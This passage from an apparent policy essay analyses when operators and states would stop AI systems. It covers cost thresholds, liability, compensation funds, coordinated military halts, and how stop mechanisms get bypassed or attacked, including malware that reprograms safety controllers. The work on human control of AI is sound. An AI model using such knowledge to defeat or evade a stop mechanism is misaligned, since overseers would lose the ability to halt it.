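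Letting more people stop a system leads to more false stops. If 200 employees can each halt a service and each has a 1% chance of doing so needlessly each year, the company should expect two false stops a year. It could tolerate two one-hour pauses but not two week-long shutdowns. A sensible rule would let anyone order a short pause and require someone more senior to decide before the pause ends whether to extend it.

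### A cheaper stop

In the worked example, cutting the cost of stopping from $50 million to $5 million lowers the operator's threshold from 12.5% to 1.25%. This change requires no new authority, and it saves the operator money on every stop.

Giving customers something to fall back on can make a costly stop more likely to be used. *Deployment Corrections* suggests an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A company can also leave a few customers connected. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer finds that people are misusing its model and sharply limits how many requests most customers can send, while emergency services and energy companies keep full access. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, says that organisations also need a plan of their own for losing their AI tools.

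Carmakers already use partial stops. When American regulators recalled about two million Teslas in 2023 over the Autosteer driver-assistance feature, Tesla sent out a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. This cost far less than taking them out of service would have. But because updates are cheaper, a company could be tempted to offer one when it should turn the system off.

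Drills make a stop less disruptive by exposing serious mistakes beforehand. While preparing for a test in 2019, American exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020 and tested it that September. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group later recommended that important trading firms take part in a test every year. A drill also shows whether the shutdown switch still works and whether staff remember how to use it.

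Gruetzemacher's argument extends this to whole countries by claiming that preparation makes leaders readier to authorise a shutdown. It implies that backup power and stockpiles of food and medicine make an AI disaster less likely, even though they don't change the AI itself. Food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though no state has acted on their findings. The argument is consistent with the formula and RAND's exercise, but it remains a prediction because no leader has yet faced the choice.

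Human staff lose skills they don't use, so a fallback that relies on them may be useless after a few years even if it looked adequate at first. A fallback can also make people too comfortable about using AI where they shouldn't. *Deployment Corrections* gives the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as a case where it may be safer to keep AI out from the start.

### Liability for missed stops and compensation for false ones

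Raising the operator's share of the loss from 5% to 50% also lowers its threshold to 1.25%. A cheaper stop lowers society's threshold as well, so the operator's threshold stays at twenty times society's. With the larger share, it is only twice society's.

| Arrangement | Society's threshold | Operator's threshold | Does the operator stop after one alarm (0.94%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625% | 12.5% | No |
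| Stopping costs $5 million | 0.0625% | 1.25% | No |
| Operator bears 50% of the loss | 0.625% | 1.25% | No |
| Both changes | 0.0625% | 0.125% | Yes |
| A fund repays 95% of the $50 million | 0.625% | 0.625% | Yes |

Neither change is enough by itself to make the operator act on the single alarm from the earlier example. Together they are.

Liability is hard to raise that far because the company in the example is judgment-proof, meaning it doesn't have enough assets to pay the damages. Legislators could require it to carry insurance, which would give the insurer a strong interest in having the system stopped. But an insurer might refuse to cover a risk it can't estimate, and the company would then have to close.

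A penalty for ignoring an alarm avoids some of this difficulty, because it doesn't have to wait for a disaster. *Deployment Corrections* suggests penalising developers that don't follow their own incident plans. After one alarm, the operator in the example expects stopping to save it about $4 million and cost it $50 million. A fine of about $46 million for carrying on would make up the difference if it were certain to be imposed, and the company could afford to pay it. If inspectors discovered only half of the ignored alarms, the fine would have to be about $92 million. The penalty would also give the company a new reason not to install a monitor, so the law would have to require one.

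Compensation repays operators for some of the cost of stopping. When governments kill a flock to contain bird flu, for example, they commonly pay the farmer for the healthy birds, partly so that farmers will report outbreaks instead of hiding them.

An AI fund would have to repay part of the cost of every stop that met agreed criteria, because after a successful stop nobody may be able to tell whether it was false. In the example, repaying 95% would make the operator's threshold for stopping equal to society's. The fund would pay out about $5 billion for each real danger that the monitor caught, compared with the $8 billion that society saves on average. That is worthwhile, but a treasury might be reluctant to pay for the 105 false stops that accompany each real danger caught. If the fund repaid the full cost, the operator would have no financial reason to avoid needless stops and might declare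 false emergencies when business was slow.

The drilling moratorium shows how large the losses from a broad stop can be. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of those losses came from the oil spill and the market, so a fund would also have to work out how much the stop had caused.

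Customer contracts can protect a developer more cheaply. *Deployment Corrections* proposes a clause that covers the developer when it restricts or withdraws a model. The clause shifts the cost of stopping to customers without reducing it, which is fair only if they knew of the risk when they signed and had a chance to arrange a fallback.

### Stopping when a military rival may not

A state can't buy insurance against losing a war. Suppose a state runs an AI system that coordinates its air defences, and that it would bear the whole $10 billion loss if the system failed dangerously. If stopping costs $50 million, the state's threshold for stopping is 0.625%. If its rival's system would also keep running, and the state values the advantage it would give up at $2 billion, the threshold rises to about 26%.

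If both states agree to halt, most of that cost disappears, even if verification is imperfect. If each thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the other will secretly carry on, the expected cost of stopping is $250 million and the threshold is about 3%.

Rival nuclear powers have paused or cut back together before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all paused nuclear tests without a treaty from late 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed with a large series that it must have prepared beforehand. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither leader waited for a treaty or inspections, but relations were unusually good and both countries had more weapons than they needed.

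An AI stop would be harder to check than either. Seismometers in other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion, but a computer that has stopped running a particular model may look the same from outside as one still running it. Inspectors would need access to the machines, perhaps with chips that report what they are running, and military commanders would see such access as spying. Inspectors would also have to consider copies at undeclared sites.

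A state that can restart its system within minutes risks less by stopping, because it can respond if its rival cheats. But the rival can restart just as quickly, so a single inspection is little evidence that it has stayed stopped. Continuous monitoring of a few agreed systems seems more realistic than a general halt. Two states could begin with systems whose failure both fear, such as those that might launch weapons by mistake.

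Few arrangements for a coordinated stop exist. Gruetzemacher lists simultaneous shutdowns in several countries among the measures the world needs but doesn't work out how they would operate. In August 2026 Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" among AI developers. Courts can enforce an agreement between rival companies, though it would also have to comply with antitrust law, but rival armies have no court that can enforce one between them.

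### Bypasses, attacks and harmful halts

Most of the stops that society wants turn out to be false alarms, and people disable devices that keep giving false alarms. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician on Deepwater Horizon, told investigators that the rig's general alarm had been set not to sound automatically because managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at night. Uber switched off automatic braking in its test car for a similar reason.

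The risk that staff will bypass a trip weakens the case for making it very sensitive. If a trip would catch 95% of dangers but staff bypass it half the time, it catches fewer than half. A less sensitive trip that catches 80% and is never bypassed is much better, even though the first ranks higher under the formula. A company can allow bypasses for maintenance if each one needs a second person's approval, expires within hours and appears in a log that outsiders read. Making the stop less disruptive also helps, since people have less reason to disable a trip that delays them by five minutes.

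A stop mechanism can also attract attackers. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The malware was built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, so the same intrusion could have blocked a necessary stop or caused a needless one. Perez argues that a system must check who is giving a stop order, and that the AI agent must not decide whether to obey it.

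It is harder to decide what should happen when contact is lost. Gruetzemacher wants a compromised breaker to disconnect the system, which prevents an attacker from keeping a dangerous AI running but also lets anyone who can damage the breaker switch off the service. That is a nuisance for a research model, but disconnecting a system that runs hospitals should trigger a tested fallback rather than simply end the service.

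Finally, some stops do more harm than continuing would have. At Chernobyl in 1986, the emergency shutdown contributed to the explosion because the tips of the control rods briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope and set too few hand brakes to hold it. Firefighters later put out a fire in the locomotive and shut off its engine, following the railway's instructions. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, derailed and killed 47 people.

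The firefighters had good reason to stop the burning engine, and nothing suggested to them that it was holding the train. Canada responded by regulating how crews secure parked trains, without making anyone slower to shut down a burning locomotive. An AI operator could likewise list in advance the tasks that depend on its system, such as balancing a power grid or keeping a patient's medication on schedule, and decide who takes over each one. Without that list, a reluctant operator can truthfully say that nobody knows what stopping the system will do.
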